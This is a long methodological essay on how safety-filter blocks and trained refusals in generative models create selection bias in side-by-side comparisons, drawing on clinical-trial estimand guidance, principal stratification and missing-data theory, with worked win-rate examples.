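# Safety-filter refusals in comparisons of generative models: dropped prompts and selection bias

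## How a safety filter leaves a gap in a model comparison

A generative model produces text, images or video in response to a written request, called a prompt. Developers and independent evaluators often compare two models by giving both the same prompts and judging which model's answers are better. Many commercial models have a safety filter, a separate component that screens prompts or outputs and can withhold the answer. When the filter withholds one model's answer to a test prompt and the other model responds, evaluators have only one answer and cannot compare the two models on that prompt.

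The obvious step is to remove any prompt that a filter blocks, which does little harm if filters fire more or less at random. But if a filter fires more often on prompts where one system would have done well, the remaining prompts favour its rival. Statisticians call this selection bias, the error that arises when the prompts an evaluator keeps differ from the full set in a way related to the result.

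### The side-by-side comparison

*Imagen 3* (2024), Google's technical report on its image generator of that name, describes a typical comparison. The team used fixed prompt sets, ranging from DALL·E 3 Eval, with 170 prompts, to GenAI-Bench, with 1,600 prompts from professional designers. For each prompt, raters saw one image from each of two models side by side and chose the one they would prefer to see if they were using such a tool, or answered "I am indifferent". The interface hid the models' names and shuffled which image appeared on the left for every rating. The team asked for a choice instead of a score out of five because scores are hard to calibrate across raters.

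The simplest summary is the win rate, the share of prompts on which raters prefer one system's answer to the other's, or the share of ratings when several people rate the same prompt. On GenAI-Bench, raters preferred Imagen 3 to Stable Diffusion 3, a rival image model, in 57.8% of ratings. Each pairing of models received 2,500 ratings, spread evenly over the prompts. The smallest prompt set had about 15 ratings per prompt and the largest had fewer than two, so losing a single prompt removes many more ratings from the smallest set.

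With more than two systems, evaluators usually turn the win rates into one number per system. The most familiar method is Elo, which comes from chess and treats each comparison as a match. In the usual convention, a system whose rating is *d* points higher than its opponent's has an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

On GenAI-Bench, Imagen 3 had an overall preference rating of 1,098 and Stable Diffusion 3 had a rating of 1,047. The 51-point gap implies that Imagen 3 would win about 57% of comparisons between the two, which is close to its actual win rate among the raters. The team compared all six models with one another, making fifteen pairings. A prompt that one model could not answer would be missing from five of them. Because the ratings depend on one another, the missing comparisons could also shift the ratings of models that had answered every prompt.

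An automatic grader can replace the human rater and is cheaper but less reliable. The Imagen 3 team checked several graders against its human ratings of how well each picture matched its prompt. The best, a version of a metric called VQAScore, agreed with people 80% of the time, while the widely used CLIP score ranked the models incorrectly in most cases.

All of this requires two answers per prompt, and how the evaluator obtains them matters. The Imagen 3 team accessed most of the outside models through their public services, as evaluators generally must when a company does not release its model. This method tests each model together with any filters its owner has put around it.

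### Where the filter sits

A filter can act before the model runs, after it runs, or both. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document from September 2026, describes an image service that does both. A language model first checks the request against OpenAI's policies and can refuse it before it reaches the image generator. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, then checks the text and any images the user has supplied. If these pass, the generator produces an image, and the safety reasoning model checks it before the user sees it.

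An input filter blocks the prompt before the model can answer, while an output filter withholds from the evaluator an answer the model has already produced, possibly a good one. Whether an output is blocked also depends on what the model generates on that attempt, so the same prompt might pass once and fail the next time.

In both cases, the missing answer is weak evidence about the model's skill. Google's Gemini documentation page *Safety and content filters* describes the filters as a barrier that does not directly influence the model's behaviour. When a filter blocks a response, it clears the content and gives the model no feedback.

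Developers can also adjust some filters. According to Google's *Safety settings*, developers who use the Gemini API (the interface through which programs call the model) can set a blocking threshold for each of several categories of harm. These adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, but protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children, always stay on. The thresholds apply to the estimated probability that content is unsafe, not to how severe the harm would be. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might be rated more probably unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", though a reader might find the second more severe. Google's cloud platform uses both probability and severity by default. Two evaluators who test the same Gemini model with the filters switched on could therefore lose different prompts, depending on their interface and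 settings.

A filter that blocks prompts based on probability will block some harmless ones. A false block is one that stops a prompt the filter was not meant to stop. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, documentation for its Claude models, warns that benign cybersecurity work and beneficial life-sciences work can both trigger the company's filters.

### Blocks and trained refusals

Developers also train models to refuse some requests themselves, without a separate filter. The difference matters for a comparison because a trained refusal is still an answer, though an unhelpful one. A rater can compare "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" with the other system's reply and pick a winner.

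*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, makes the same distinction under different names. A refusal is "system-level" if the system returns an error message or no output, and "model-level" if the model writes that it declines. On the benchmark's deliberately risky prompts, most of GPT-5's refusals in text tasks were model-level, while most of Gemini 2.5's were system-level. In image tasks, both systems produced only system-level refusals. Two systems could therefore refuse equally often but leave very different numbers of gaps in a comparison, and image comparisons seem especially prone to these gaps.

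To find the trained refusals, Lee and colleagues searched the first 20 characters of each reply for phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot", and checked by hand that the list caught them all. The same list may not work as well for other models. Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, labelled 1,706 replies from an early ChatGPT and found a continuum between complying and refusing. The model complied in 1,060 cases and rejected the request outright in 346. In 215 it answered a related but more acceptable question, in 61 it contradicted an assumption in the prompt, in 21 it disowned an answer before giving it, and in 3 it urged the user to consider ethics or safety. A keyword search would probably miss many of the softer cases. This is less of a problem in a side-by-side comparison, since raters can judge a partial answer on its merits.

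### What reaches the evaluator

A script sends the prompts and stores whatever comes back, so evaluators rarely see the answers as they arrive. A safety-filter block can take several forms in the stored results.

A blocked request often returns an error. OpenAI's *Image generation*, the developer guide to its image models, gives the error code "moderation_blocked", which may come with a note on whether the block occurred at the input or output stage. In the Gemini API, a block returns HTTP status 400, the general code for a bad request, along with the code "safety". On Google's cloud platform, however, a blocked response looks like a normal one until the script checks its text, which is "None", and its stop reason, which is "SAFETY".

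Claude's interface also returns a block as a success. The response has HTTP status 200, an empty content field and the stop reason "refusal" (Anthropic's word here for what this report calls a filter block). Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* points out that monitoring based only on error rates will miss these blocks, and that a blocked request in a large batch is marked "succeeded". The filter can also stop an answer partway through, leaving the script with a fragment. Anthropic tells developers to discard the fragment, but a careless evaluator might grade it as a very poor reply.

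Image systems can also return a placeholder in place of a filtered image. Stable Diffusion, an openly available image model, returned a black square when its built-in filter detected unsuitable content (Boykis, 2022). A person recognises the square at once, but an automatic metric scores it like any other picture. The squares could also replace acceptable images, and *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) avoided the built-in filter because of its high false positive rate.

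Responses can also be missing for reasons unrelated to safety filters, such as a dropped connection, an overloaded server, or an evaluator exceeding the permitted number of requests per minute. A reply may also be cut short, or contain no visible text, because the model reached its length limit, which Google's cloud platform reports with a separate code. OpenAI advises developers to wait and retry after rate-limit and server failures, but not to resend a blocked image request without changing it. The same reasoning applies to evaluation. Retrying after a network error usually produces the missing response, because the error is unrelated to the prompt's content, but Anthropic notes that resending a blocked request to the same model usually produces another block.

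The two are not always easy to separate. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes safeguards on its most cyber-capable models that can suspend access for a whole organisation after enough suspicious traffic. Every request then returns the error "cyber_policy". An evaluator running a security benchmark could therefore lose later prompts that no filter would have blocked individually.

A switch to another model is the hardest case to notice because no answer appears to be missing. As of May 2026, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* described automated monitors that sent suspicious requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cybersecurity tasks. The request logs showed which model had responded, but OpenAI was still adding on-screen notices to its products. An evaluator who did not check the logs would have credited GPT-5.2's answers to GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic offers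 a similar switch as an option, and its responses identify the model that answered.

### One blocked prompt, four treatments

Suppose an evaluator compares two image systems, A and B, on 100 prompts. One prompt asks for a watercolour of a nurse cleaning a child's scraped knee. System A returns a watercolour. System B's model also generates one, but its output filter blocks the image because it shows a child and blood together, and the evaluator receives an error code. Retrying produces the same error. On the other 99 prompts, raters prefer A's picture 49 times and B's 50 times.

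The evaluator can do four things with the nurse:

1. Drop the prompt for both systems, known here as dropping on either side: the kept set, meaning the prompts that remain, has 99 members, and B wins by 50 to 49.
2. Drop it for B only, or per-model dropping: no pair is left to judge, but in scores that each system earns alone, such as an average grade, A's average covers 100 prompts and B's covers 99.
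3. Count it as B's failure: A gains a win, and the result is a tie at 50 each.
4. Obtain a substitute answer, typically from a fallback, a second and usually weaker model that answers when a filter blocks the first: raters compare the substitute with A's picture, and the result is either 51 to 49 for B or a tie.

A lead of one prompt in a hundred could easily be due to chance. The example shows only that the treatment of refusals directly affects the score, even when the pictures and raters stay the same.

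Evaluators may make this choice unknowingly by leaving their software on its default settings. Inspect, a widely used evaluation framework published by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), passes a refusal on to scoring like any other output by default. The refusal then typically receives a zero, as in the third treatment, which the institute's documentation calls "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". If an evaluator turns on the "fail_on_refusal" option, a filter block instead stops the test item with an error that names the model and the category of the refusal.

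## What a comparison with blocked prompts can measure

Whether a blocked prompt should score zero depends on what the evaluator wants to find out. Someone choosing an image service for an office wants to know what the service will deliver with its filter in place. A researcher comparing companies' image models may not care about the filter. Both could publish a "win rate", and the two figures could favour different systems even if both were correct.

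The evaluator needs to state exactly what the score should estimate, including the prompts and the system it refers to. Statisticians call this target quantity an estimand. Clinical trials have a similar problem because patients may switch drugs, stop treatment or die before anyone can measure the result, so medicine has formal guidance on estimands. The standard reference is ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), known as E9(R1). Drug regulators and companies agree on common rules through ICH, the International Council for Harmonisation. The FDA, the US regulator, issued the same guidance as *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021).

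### Four target quantities

Take two systems, A and B, and *N* test prompts. For each prompt, let *w* be 1 if raters prefer A's answer, 0 if they prefer B's, and ½ if they have no preference. A's win rate could then mean any of the following:

- Unfiltered quality: the average of *w* over all *N* prompts, judged on the answers the two models give with their safety filters switched off.
- Quality where both answer: the average of *w* over the kept set alone.
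- Delivered service: the average of *w* over all *N* prompts, where *w* is 1 if a filter blocks only B, 0 if a filter blocks only A, and ½ if filters block both.
- Service with substitutes: the average of *w* over all *N* prompts, judged on whatever each system finally returns, including answers from a fallback.

All four use the same ratings for prompts that both systems answer and differ only in how they treat the rest. The choice among them hardly matters when blocks are very rare, as in *AtelierEval* (2026), a test of how well people and language models write prompts for image generators. One generator declined 5 of 7,200 prompts and the others declined none. The choice matters a great deal in *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark that hides its questions in stories, where a filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts.

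### The matching strategies in clinical trials

ICH calls the complication an intercurrent event, which occurs after treatment begins and affects what a measurement means or whether it exists. In a model comparison, the prompt corresponds to the patient, the system to the treatment, and the block to the intercurrent event.

The guideline separates these events from ordinary missing data, such as data lost when a patient leaves the study. A dropped connection is ordinary missing data, but a filter block is part of how the system behaves, so the evaluator has to decide how the question should account for it. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) adapted the framework to AI but put the handling of missing data under data acquisition. The clinical version seems more suitable for safety filters.

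Each of the four quantities corresponds to one of ICH's strategies:

| Target quantity | ICH strategy | Treatment of a blocked prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered quality | Hypothetical: imagine that the event did not occur | Judge the answer the model would give without the filter |
| Quality where both answer | Principal stratum: study only cases in which the event would not occur | Leave the prompt out |
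| Delivered service | Composite variable: make the event part of the outcome | Count a loss for the blocked system |
| Service with substitutes | Treatment policy: use the final outcome whether or not the event occurred | Judge the substitute |

A fallback is like rescue medication, which doctors give when the assigned treatment is not enough. Under a treatment policy strategy, researchers measure patients' health at the end whether or not they received rescue medication. This generally cannot work for patients who die, because there is no later health to measure. Similarly, a blocked prompt with no working fallback leaves no output to measure, so an evaluator who wants to measure the service with its fallbacks included needs another rule for these prompts.

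ICH also describes a fifth strategy, "while on treatment", which uses only what happened before the event. It would apply if a filter stopped a text answer partway through and the evaluator graded the fragment. Grading the fragment is rarely sensible, because the grade would depend heavily on when the filter fired.

### Principal stratification

Frangakis and Rubin introduced the term "principal strata" in 2002. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, explained the idea with an imaginary drug trial that measures quality of life after two years. Some patients die before then, so they have no quality of life to measure. Rubin sorted the patients by whether they would survive with the drug and whether they would survive without it, which gives four groups, or strata.

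Prompts sort in the same way. If survival becomes getting past the filter, the drug becomes system A and no drug becomes system B, Rubin's numbers look like this:

| Stratum | Share of prompts | A's average score | B's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answer | 20% | 900 | 700 |
| Only A answers | 40% | 600 | none |
| Only B answers | 20% | none | 800 |
| Neither answers | 20% | none | none |

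On the prompts that both models answer, A is 200 points better. Per-model dropping makes B appear 50 points better, because A's average is (20 × 900 + 40 × 600) / 60 = 700 and B's is (20 × 700 + 20 × 800) / 40 = 750. A's average is lower because it includes a large group of prompts on which A scored only 600 and which B's filter blocked. Rubin calls the equivalent comparison of surviving patients "simply wrong in general".

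Dropping a prompt when either side's answer is blocked avoids this error because both averages then cover the same prompts, but it also discards good answers. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) compared four combinations of English and Norwegian as prompt and response languages. Filters blocked 26 of the 1,400 intended responses. Removing all of a model's answers to a question whenever a filter had blocked any of the four versions discarded 52 responses, half of which had not been blocked.

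An evaluator can send the same prompt to both systems and see which filters block it. This is a large advantage over medical trials, where each patient either receives the drug or does not, so researchers cannot tell which stratum the patient belongs to.

Dawid and Didelez (2012) argued in *Imagine a Can Opener* that principal strata are meaningful only when something measurable in advance determines which units belong to each one. An input filter that always gives the same result for the same prompt meets that condition, which partly answers their objection. An output filter may not meet it, because its result can change between attempts. The evaluator would then have to run each prompt several times and set a rule for mixed results.

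Pearl (2011), in *Principal Stratification*, worried instead that researchers may study a stratum because it is convenient and lose sight of their original question. Pearl accepted that a stratum can sometimes be the real subject, as with patients who would survive under either treatment. This is probably uncommon in model comparisons, because few users care only about prompts that two companies' filters both allow, although that might be nearly true of someone who avoids sensitive topics.

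### Whether the blocked answer exists

A model's quality without its safety filter depends on answers the evaluator has not seen. An output filter withholds an answer the model has already generated. If an input filter blocked the prompt before the model could answer, the company could switch the filter off and send the prompt again, though the model might still refuse because it was trained to.

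Even so, the evaluator has to specify the hypothetical exactly. FDA gives the example of a trial that asks how patients would do "if the patient does not take additional medication", which could mean that the medication is unavailable or that the patient doesn't need it. "If the filter had not fired" is just as ambiguous. In the earlier example of a watercolour of a nurse cleaning a child's knee, it could mean that the filter was off, in which case raters would judge the withheld picture. It could also mean that the model painted a knee without blood, a different picture that didn't trigger the filter.

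Rewording a blocked prompt also changes what the comparison measures. In *EnigmaForge*, the filter on Claude Opus 5 blocked all 120 presentations in a formal style but let through some presentations in prose. Unfiltered quality is therefore most clearly defined as the quality of the same model's output, with the same prompt and settings, when only the filter is switched off.

A trained refusal can't be switched off like a separate safety filter. The refusal came from the model, so getting a different answer means changing the model. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that steers models past their refusals to score the underlying response, and classes this as an intervention on the model. Another steering method, or different training, could produce a better or worse answer, and it is unclear which would count as the missing one. The missing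 value is undefined, like quality of life after death in Rubin's description, so it can't be filled in.

The FDA is sceptical of a similar question about how patients who stopped a drug because of its side effects would have done had they continued. Being unable to tolerate the drug may itself be evidence that it would not have helped them. By the same reasoning, evaluators should usually judge a trained refusal as it stands and reserve the hypothetical strategy for separate filters.

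Unfiltered quality is well defined, but it is not useful to everyone. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the public version of Claude Mythos 5, with filters for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, points out that a score without those filters would describe a version the public could not use. A customer therefore has good reason to ignore the score, but a researcher studying the state of the technology might still want it.

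### The argument for dropping

The argument for dropping a prompt if either system blocks it is roughly that a block is not a defect in image quality, and a rater cannot compare an image with nothing. On this view, evaluators should compare quality only on prompts that both systems answer.

The claim that a block is not a defect is most convincing for input filters. Claude Fable 5.1 scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 *EnigmaForge* attempts that got past the filter, which included several of the benchmark's hardest puzzles. Fourteen attempts are too few to establish how it would have done on the other 585, but scoring those as zero would not measure its ability to solve the puzzles.

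Dropping a prompt is harder to defend on these grounds when an output filter blocks the result. Suppose two image models receive a harmless request for a beach scene, and one draws swimmers while the other draws a nude, which its filter blocks. The second model's mistake caused the block, and dropping the prompt hides that mistake. In principle, the bad picture deserves a low rating and the block itself does not, but an outside evaluator cannot see the picture. Where error messages show whether the prompt or the output was blocked, evaluators could at least treat the two cases separately.

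Comparing an image with nothing is easy in one sense, since almost anyone who needs a picture would prefer one to an error message. Raters also compare trained refusals with other answers. For *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI asked three to five people to review each pair of answers to prompts about illicit behaviour, including answers from a model trained to refuse. The reviewers considered both safety and the balance between safety and helpfulness.

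A written refusal has content to judge, such as an explanation or an offer of safer help. An error code has none, so a preference for the other system's picture shows only that the other system returned a picture, which the evaluator already knew.

Scoring a non-answer for its content can also produce meaningless results. Kashif and colleagues ran 154 trained refusals through seven tools for detecting bias. HurtLex, a word list, flagged every refusal, while toxic-bert, a classifier, flagged none. HurtLex flagged them because the list contains the word "can" and the software had split "can't" in two.

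Assigning a number to a missing answer also requires a value judgement. A designer with a deadline may prefer a poor picture to none, while a patient may be better off with no medical advice than with wrong advice. Rubin shows how scoring death as zero can hide a drug's benefit. If the four strata in the drug trial were the same size, the average effect on quality of life would be (200 + 600 − 800 + 0) / 4 = 0. The drug would appear useless, even though it improves quality of life in the only group where a comparison is possible and doesn't change the overall survival rate.

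Both premises therefore hold with some qualification, but they support only the conclusion that A's answers are better on prompts that both systems answer. They do not show that A is the better model overall, because the systems might compare differently on the blocked prompts.

Blocked prompts can differ as a group from the rest. In one of the two datasets that Kashif and colleagues tested, Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 requests involving North Koreans and 20 of 60 involving Americans. Dropping the refusals removed this difference from the bias audit. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) kept 76.8% of 15,000 questions after removing refusals to focus on "substantive model outputs". The removed questions typically concerned personal experiences, emotions or physical sensations, so the results describe performance on other kinds of question.

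Dropping a prompt when either model refuses it is a reasonable way to compare quality on the prompts both answer, provided the report also gives coverage, the share of prompts that remain. Kashif and colleagues similarly recommend that bias audits report each group's refusal rate next to the scores for completed answers. The FDA advises researchers who study a principal stratum to give the proportion of patients in it, if they can.

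### Three test cases

Suppose 80 of 100 prompts are easy and 20 are hard. Models A and B each win 40 of the easy prompts, and B's filter blocks all the hard ones. On the prompts both models answer, A's win rate is 50%. For delivered service, A's win rate is 60%, because A also wins the 20 hard prompts by default. If B has a fallback that wins 4 of those 20, A's win rate for service with substitutes is 56%.

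Without the filter, either system could be better. If B's model would have won 15 of the hard prompts, A's win rate is 45%, and if it would have won only 5, A's is 55%. The 50% figure is the same in both cases, so readers cannot use it to tell an excellent model with a strict filter from a weak model whose filter blocks hard prompts it would mostly have lost. Reporting B's 80% coverage would alert readers to the problem, but they still could not tell which case applied.

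The other two cases depend on the filter's purpose. A justified block, unlike a false block, stops a prompt that the filter's owner meant to stop.

Suppose a prompt asks how to make a nerve agent. A provides instructions, and B's filter blocks the request. A then wins on delivered service, as defined above, for a dangerous answer, which is plainly the wrong result for a measure of good service. Dropping the prompt avoids this but gives B no credit for blocking the request. Unfiltered quality still matters to someone assessing what would happen if B's filter failed.

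The simplest fix is to separate harmful prompts in advance and count blocking them as a success. ICH allows different strategies for different events within one study, and some AI researchers already work this way. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) counted refusals as correct on disinformation prompts and excluded refusals from its other tests. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) used 720 prompts from harmful sets and 250 from a safe one, and recorded whether the model answered, the model refused, or the filter blocked the input or output.

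Suppose a pupil asks why some bacteria survive antibiotics, and B's filter wrongly blocks the question as one about biological weapons. B's model would probably have answered well, so unfiltered quality might show little difference between the systems. Dropping the prompt removes the pupil's bad experience from the result. Measuring delivered service rightly counts the refusal against B. A fallback could probably handle such an easy question, in which case service with substitutes would show little or no loss.

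How often filters block questions like this has to be measured. Whether a block counts as justified can also depend on the owner's policy. If B's owner had deliberately banned every question about bacteria, the block would count as justified, but the pupil would be no better served. An evaluator who wants to measure how well a system serves its users should therefore decide which prompts deserve an answer independently of the owner's policy.

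A single refusal rate doesn't separate refusals of harmful prompts from refusals of benign ones. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested models on 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 benign items. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 refused similar totals, 94 and 89 of the 200, but Sonnet 5 refused 37 of the benign items, compared with 18 for Opus 4.8.

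## How dropping prompts changes win rates and rankings

Suppose an evaluator wants A's unfiltered win rate over all the test prompts. If the evaluator drops every prompt that either model's filter refuses, the result is A's win rate on the kept prompts instead. The selection bias is the difference between these two rates, and simple arithmetic gives an exact formula for it.

### The bias identity

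Let *k* be the share of prompts the evaluator keeps and *d* the share dropped, so that *k* + *d* = 1. A's full win rate is the average of its win rates on the kept and dropped prompts, weighted by their numbers:

full = *k* × kept + *d* × dropped.

Replacing *k* with 1 − *d* and rearranging gives

kept − full = *d* × (kept − dropped).

If an evaluator drops 10% of the prompts, and model A would have won on those prompts 20 percentage points more often than on the rest, A's win rate on the kept prompts is 2 points lower than it would have been on the full set. The bias is zero if A would have won equally often on the kept and dropped prompts.

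The formula holds regardless of why the filters fired. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) derives the same relation for benchmarks that omit whole questions. The formula applies to any score averaged over prompts, such as accuracy or a mean grade, but not to a median or an Elo rating.

The evaluator knows *d* and the kept win rate but not the dropped win rate, so coverage alone is a poor predictor of the bias. Survey researchers have the same problem with people who don't respond. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013), a review of the problem in social surveys, cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and the bias. In another comparison, a quick survey with a 25% response rate and a more rigorous one with a 50% response rate gave statistically indistinguishable results on 77 of 84 measures.

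An equivalent form of the identity shows more directly how selection creates the bias. For each prompt, let *w* be A's result, scored as before, and let *r* be 1 if the evaluator keeps the prompt and 0 otherwise. The average of *r* × *w* over all prompts is *k* × kept, because dropped prompts contribute nothing. The covariance of *r* and *w*, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

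Cov(*r*, *w*) = *k* × kept − *k* × full.

Dividing by *k* gives

kept − full = Cov(*r*, *w*) / *k*.

The covariance is positive if A tends to win the prompts that remain, in which case dropping makes A look better than it is.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, applies this formula to surveys and other large datasets, and breaks it down further:

kept − full = *ρ* × √(*d* / *k*) × *σ*.

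Here *ρ* is the correlation between *r* and *w*, and *σ* is the standard deviation of *w*. The formula does not include the number of prompts. If a filter blocks the same kinds of prompt at the same rates, a benchmark of 100,000 prompts has the same bias as one of 1,000, but its much narrower confidence interval makes the biased result look more certain. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

Even a tiny correlation can matter in a very large dataset. Meng used survey data on the 2016 US presidential election to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. With a correlation of that size, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

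### A worked example

In a hypothetical comparison on 1,000 image prompts, model A wins 45% of the 800 ordinary prompts and would win 75% of the other 200, which ask for pictures of people. A's full win rate would be (360 + 150) / 1,000 = 51.0%, so A would narrowly win.

Now suppose B's filter blocks 120 of the 200 people prompts at random. The evaluator keeps the other 880 prompts. A wins 360 of the 800 ordinary prompts and 60 of the 80 remaining people prompts. Its win rate is 420 / 880 = 47.7%, so B appears to be the better system.

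The identity gives the same result. The evaluator dropped 12% of the prompts, and A would have won 75% of those, so the bias is 0.12 × (47.7 − 75) = −3.3 points. In the covariance form, the average of *r* × *w* is 0.42 and *k* × full is 0.88 × 0.51 = 0.4488, so the covariance is −0.0288. Dividing this by 0.88 also gives −3.3 points.

If the evaluator instead counts the 120 blocks as B's losses, A has 540 wins and a win rate of 54.0%. This figure is correct for the service as delivered, but it is 3 points higher than A's win rate would be without the filter, because A would have lost 30 of the blocked prompts.

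If A's filter blocks the same 120 prompts and B's filter blocks none, the kept set is the same, so dropping the blocked prompts again gives A a win rate of 47.7%. Counting them as losses for A gives 420 / 1,000 = 42.0%.

| Whose filter blocks the 120 prompts | A's win rate, unfiltered | After dropping | With blocks counted as losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's | 51.0% | 47.7% | 54.0% |
| A's | 51.0% | 47.7% | 42.0% |

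The bias from dropping prompts depends on which prompts are dropped, not on whose filter blocked them. B benefits from its own filter here only because the filter removes prompts that B would mostly have lost. When A's filter blocks the same prompts, A loses the comparison because of its own filter. If B's filter had instead blocked 120 ordinary prompts at random, A would have won 456 of the remaining 880, or 51.8%, and B would have been slightly worse off. Dropping prompts therefore does not always help the company with the stricter filter, even though it removes that company's failures. Which prompts filters block in practice is an empirical question.

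B's coverage in this example is 88%, which might not cause concern. The National Research Council notes that officials require an analysis of nonresponse bias for surveys sponsored by the US government when the expected response rate is below 80%.

A larger benchmark would make the wrong result look more certain. With 10,000 prompts in the same proportions, A's kept win rate would still be 47.7%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 46.7% to 48.8%, excluding both a tie and the true figure of 51.0%. In the original example, a random sample of about 190 of the 1,000 prompts, with none dropped by filters, would typically give a win rate about as close to 51.0% as the 880 kept prompts do.

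An evaluator who has only the kept results can at least work out how different the dropped prompts would have to be to change the winner. A has 420 wins and needs 500 for a tie, so it would have to win 80 of the 120 dropped prompts, or 66.7%. That is 18.9 points above its kept win rate. In general, when A is behind on the kept set, the gap between its dropped and kept win rates must exceed

(½ − kept) / *d*.

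For benchmark scores, Li calls the equivalent threshold the break-even. The threshold is lowest when the comparison is close and the evaluator has dropped many prompts. The evaluator cannot tell from the kept data whether the real gap exceeds the threshold.

Li also measured a reversal in a real benchmark, where a fixed rule rather than a safety filter had removed the data. The benchmark, WN18RR, tests how well models predict links between word meanings, and it leaves out an average of 63% of the possible answers to each question. On the benchmark's own list of answers, the model DistMult led the model ConvE by 0.0057 on AUC, a measure of how highly a model ranks the correct answer. On the full list, ConvE led by 0.0104. ConvE's AUC relative to DistMult's was 0.0253 higher on the excluded answers than on the kept ones, well above the break-even of 0.0090 beyond which the ranking reverses.

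This was the only reversal among 15 pairs of models, even though most of the possible answers were missing. It disappeared when Li reweighted the excluded answers to resemble the kept ones in how often they appeared in the training data. Large exclusions can evidently leave most winners unchanged, and the closest comparisons are the most likely to reverse.

### When dropping costs only precision

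Dropping blocked prompts loses data but doesn't otherwise harm the comparison if the blocks are unrelated to the result. Rubin (1976) set out in *Inference and Missing Data* when an analyst can ignore the process that made data go missing, and statisticians now sort missing data into three classes based on that work.

*Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, a textbook introduction, defines data as "missing completely at random" if every case has the same probability of being missing. Suppose a faulty server lost 120 of the 1,000 prompts by chance. This would make A's win rate less precise but would not bias it. The win rate on the remaining 880 prompts would still be 51.0% on average, and would typically be within about 0.6 points of that. If the prompts are treated as a sample from a larger pool, the standard error of the win rate would rise only from about 1.6 points to 1.7.

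Data are "missing at random" if the probability that a value is missing depends only on things the analyst has recorded. The 1,000-prompt example fits this definition because B's filter blocks a random 60% of people prompts and no ordinary ones. Dropping the blocked prompts biases the win rate, but the 80 surviving people prompts still represent the 120 blocked ones fairly, so an evaluator who had labelled the prompts could correct the error by reweighting. A 2005 US education survey had a similar problem because women were more likely to respond than men, and weighting the answers by sex resolved it.

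Data are "missing not at random" if the probability that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for everything recorded. An output filter can easily cause this. Suppose B's model sometimes draws people badly, in ways that also set off its filter. A might then win 90% of the 120 blocked people prompts and 52.5% of the 80 that remain, which is still 75% of all 200. A's win rate on the kept prompts falls to 45.7%. Reweighting by prompt type raises it only to 46.5%, far from the 51.0% on all prompts, because the remaining people prompts no longer represent the blocked ones.

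Estimates of volunteering in the United States have the same problem. According to the National Research Council, people who volunteer are also more likely to answer surveys, even within the same demographic group, so the usual adjustments cannot remove the bias.

Rubin's conditions also depend on the method of analysis. For conventional inference, such as an ordinary confidence interval for a win rate, the data must be missing at random and "observed at random", which means roughly that which values are missing does not depend on the recorded values either. For Bayesian and likelihood methods, it is enough that the data are missing at random and that the parameters that determine which data are missing are separate from those under study. A Bayesian model that estimates a win rate for each type of prompt could therefore correct for the dropped prompts in the original 1,000-prompt example,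 but a simple average of the kept prompts could not.

A single score is unbiased whenever the covariance is zero, even if prompts aren't dropped completely at random. If A won 45% of both people prompts and ordinary prompts, B's filter could block every picture of a person without changing A's expected win rate. The same blocks could still bias another score, such as one for how realistic the faces look, so evaluators have to consider the bias separately for each score they report.

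Dropping prompts can also distort each model's score without distorting the comparison between models. Suppose that, without safety filters, models A and B would each answer 80% of 800 easy questions and 30% of 200 hard ones correctly, but B's filter blocks all the hard ones. If every question that either model refuses is dropped, both models score 80% instead of their true 70%. Their accuracy is overstated, but the tie is correct because dropping the hard questions raises both scores equally. The comparison here would be biased only if the models differed in accuracy on the dropped questions.

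Safety blocks have no settled place in this scheme. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) tests a statistical method on simulated results with gaps of all three kinds. It lists safety refusals alongside slow connections and rate limits as causes of completely random gaps, but also uses items that trigger safety mechanisms as an example of data missing not at random. Gaps from a safety filter are unlikely to be completely random, because the filter is designed to respond to content. Gaps from an input filter might come close to "missing at random" if the evaluator had labelled the prompts by the features the filter reacts to.

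Results can also be missing because the grader declined to judge. *JudgeSense* (2026), a test of language models that grade other models' answers, found that one judge declined a quarter of the items in a relevance task while another declined none of them. Rewording the instructions could also change whether a judge answered. Comparing two wordings only on the answered items can therefore bias the result, because the wordings affect which items are answered. *JudgeSense* also reports worst-case bounds for this reason. Comparisons between two systems have the same problem, since each system's filter helps determine which prompts are kept.

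Even technical failures may not be random. *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of language models' ability to assess their own abilities, tested whether failed requests and unreadable answers were related to factors such as the model, subject and question difficulty, and the results suggested that they were. The treatment of these missing answers changed the size of the benchmark's main result, but not its direction. One kind of failure fell by 72.9% between two test conditions when missing answers were dropped, but by only 55.5% when they were counted as wrong.

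### Comparisons of many models

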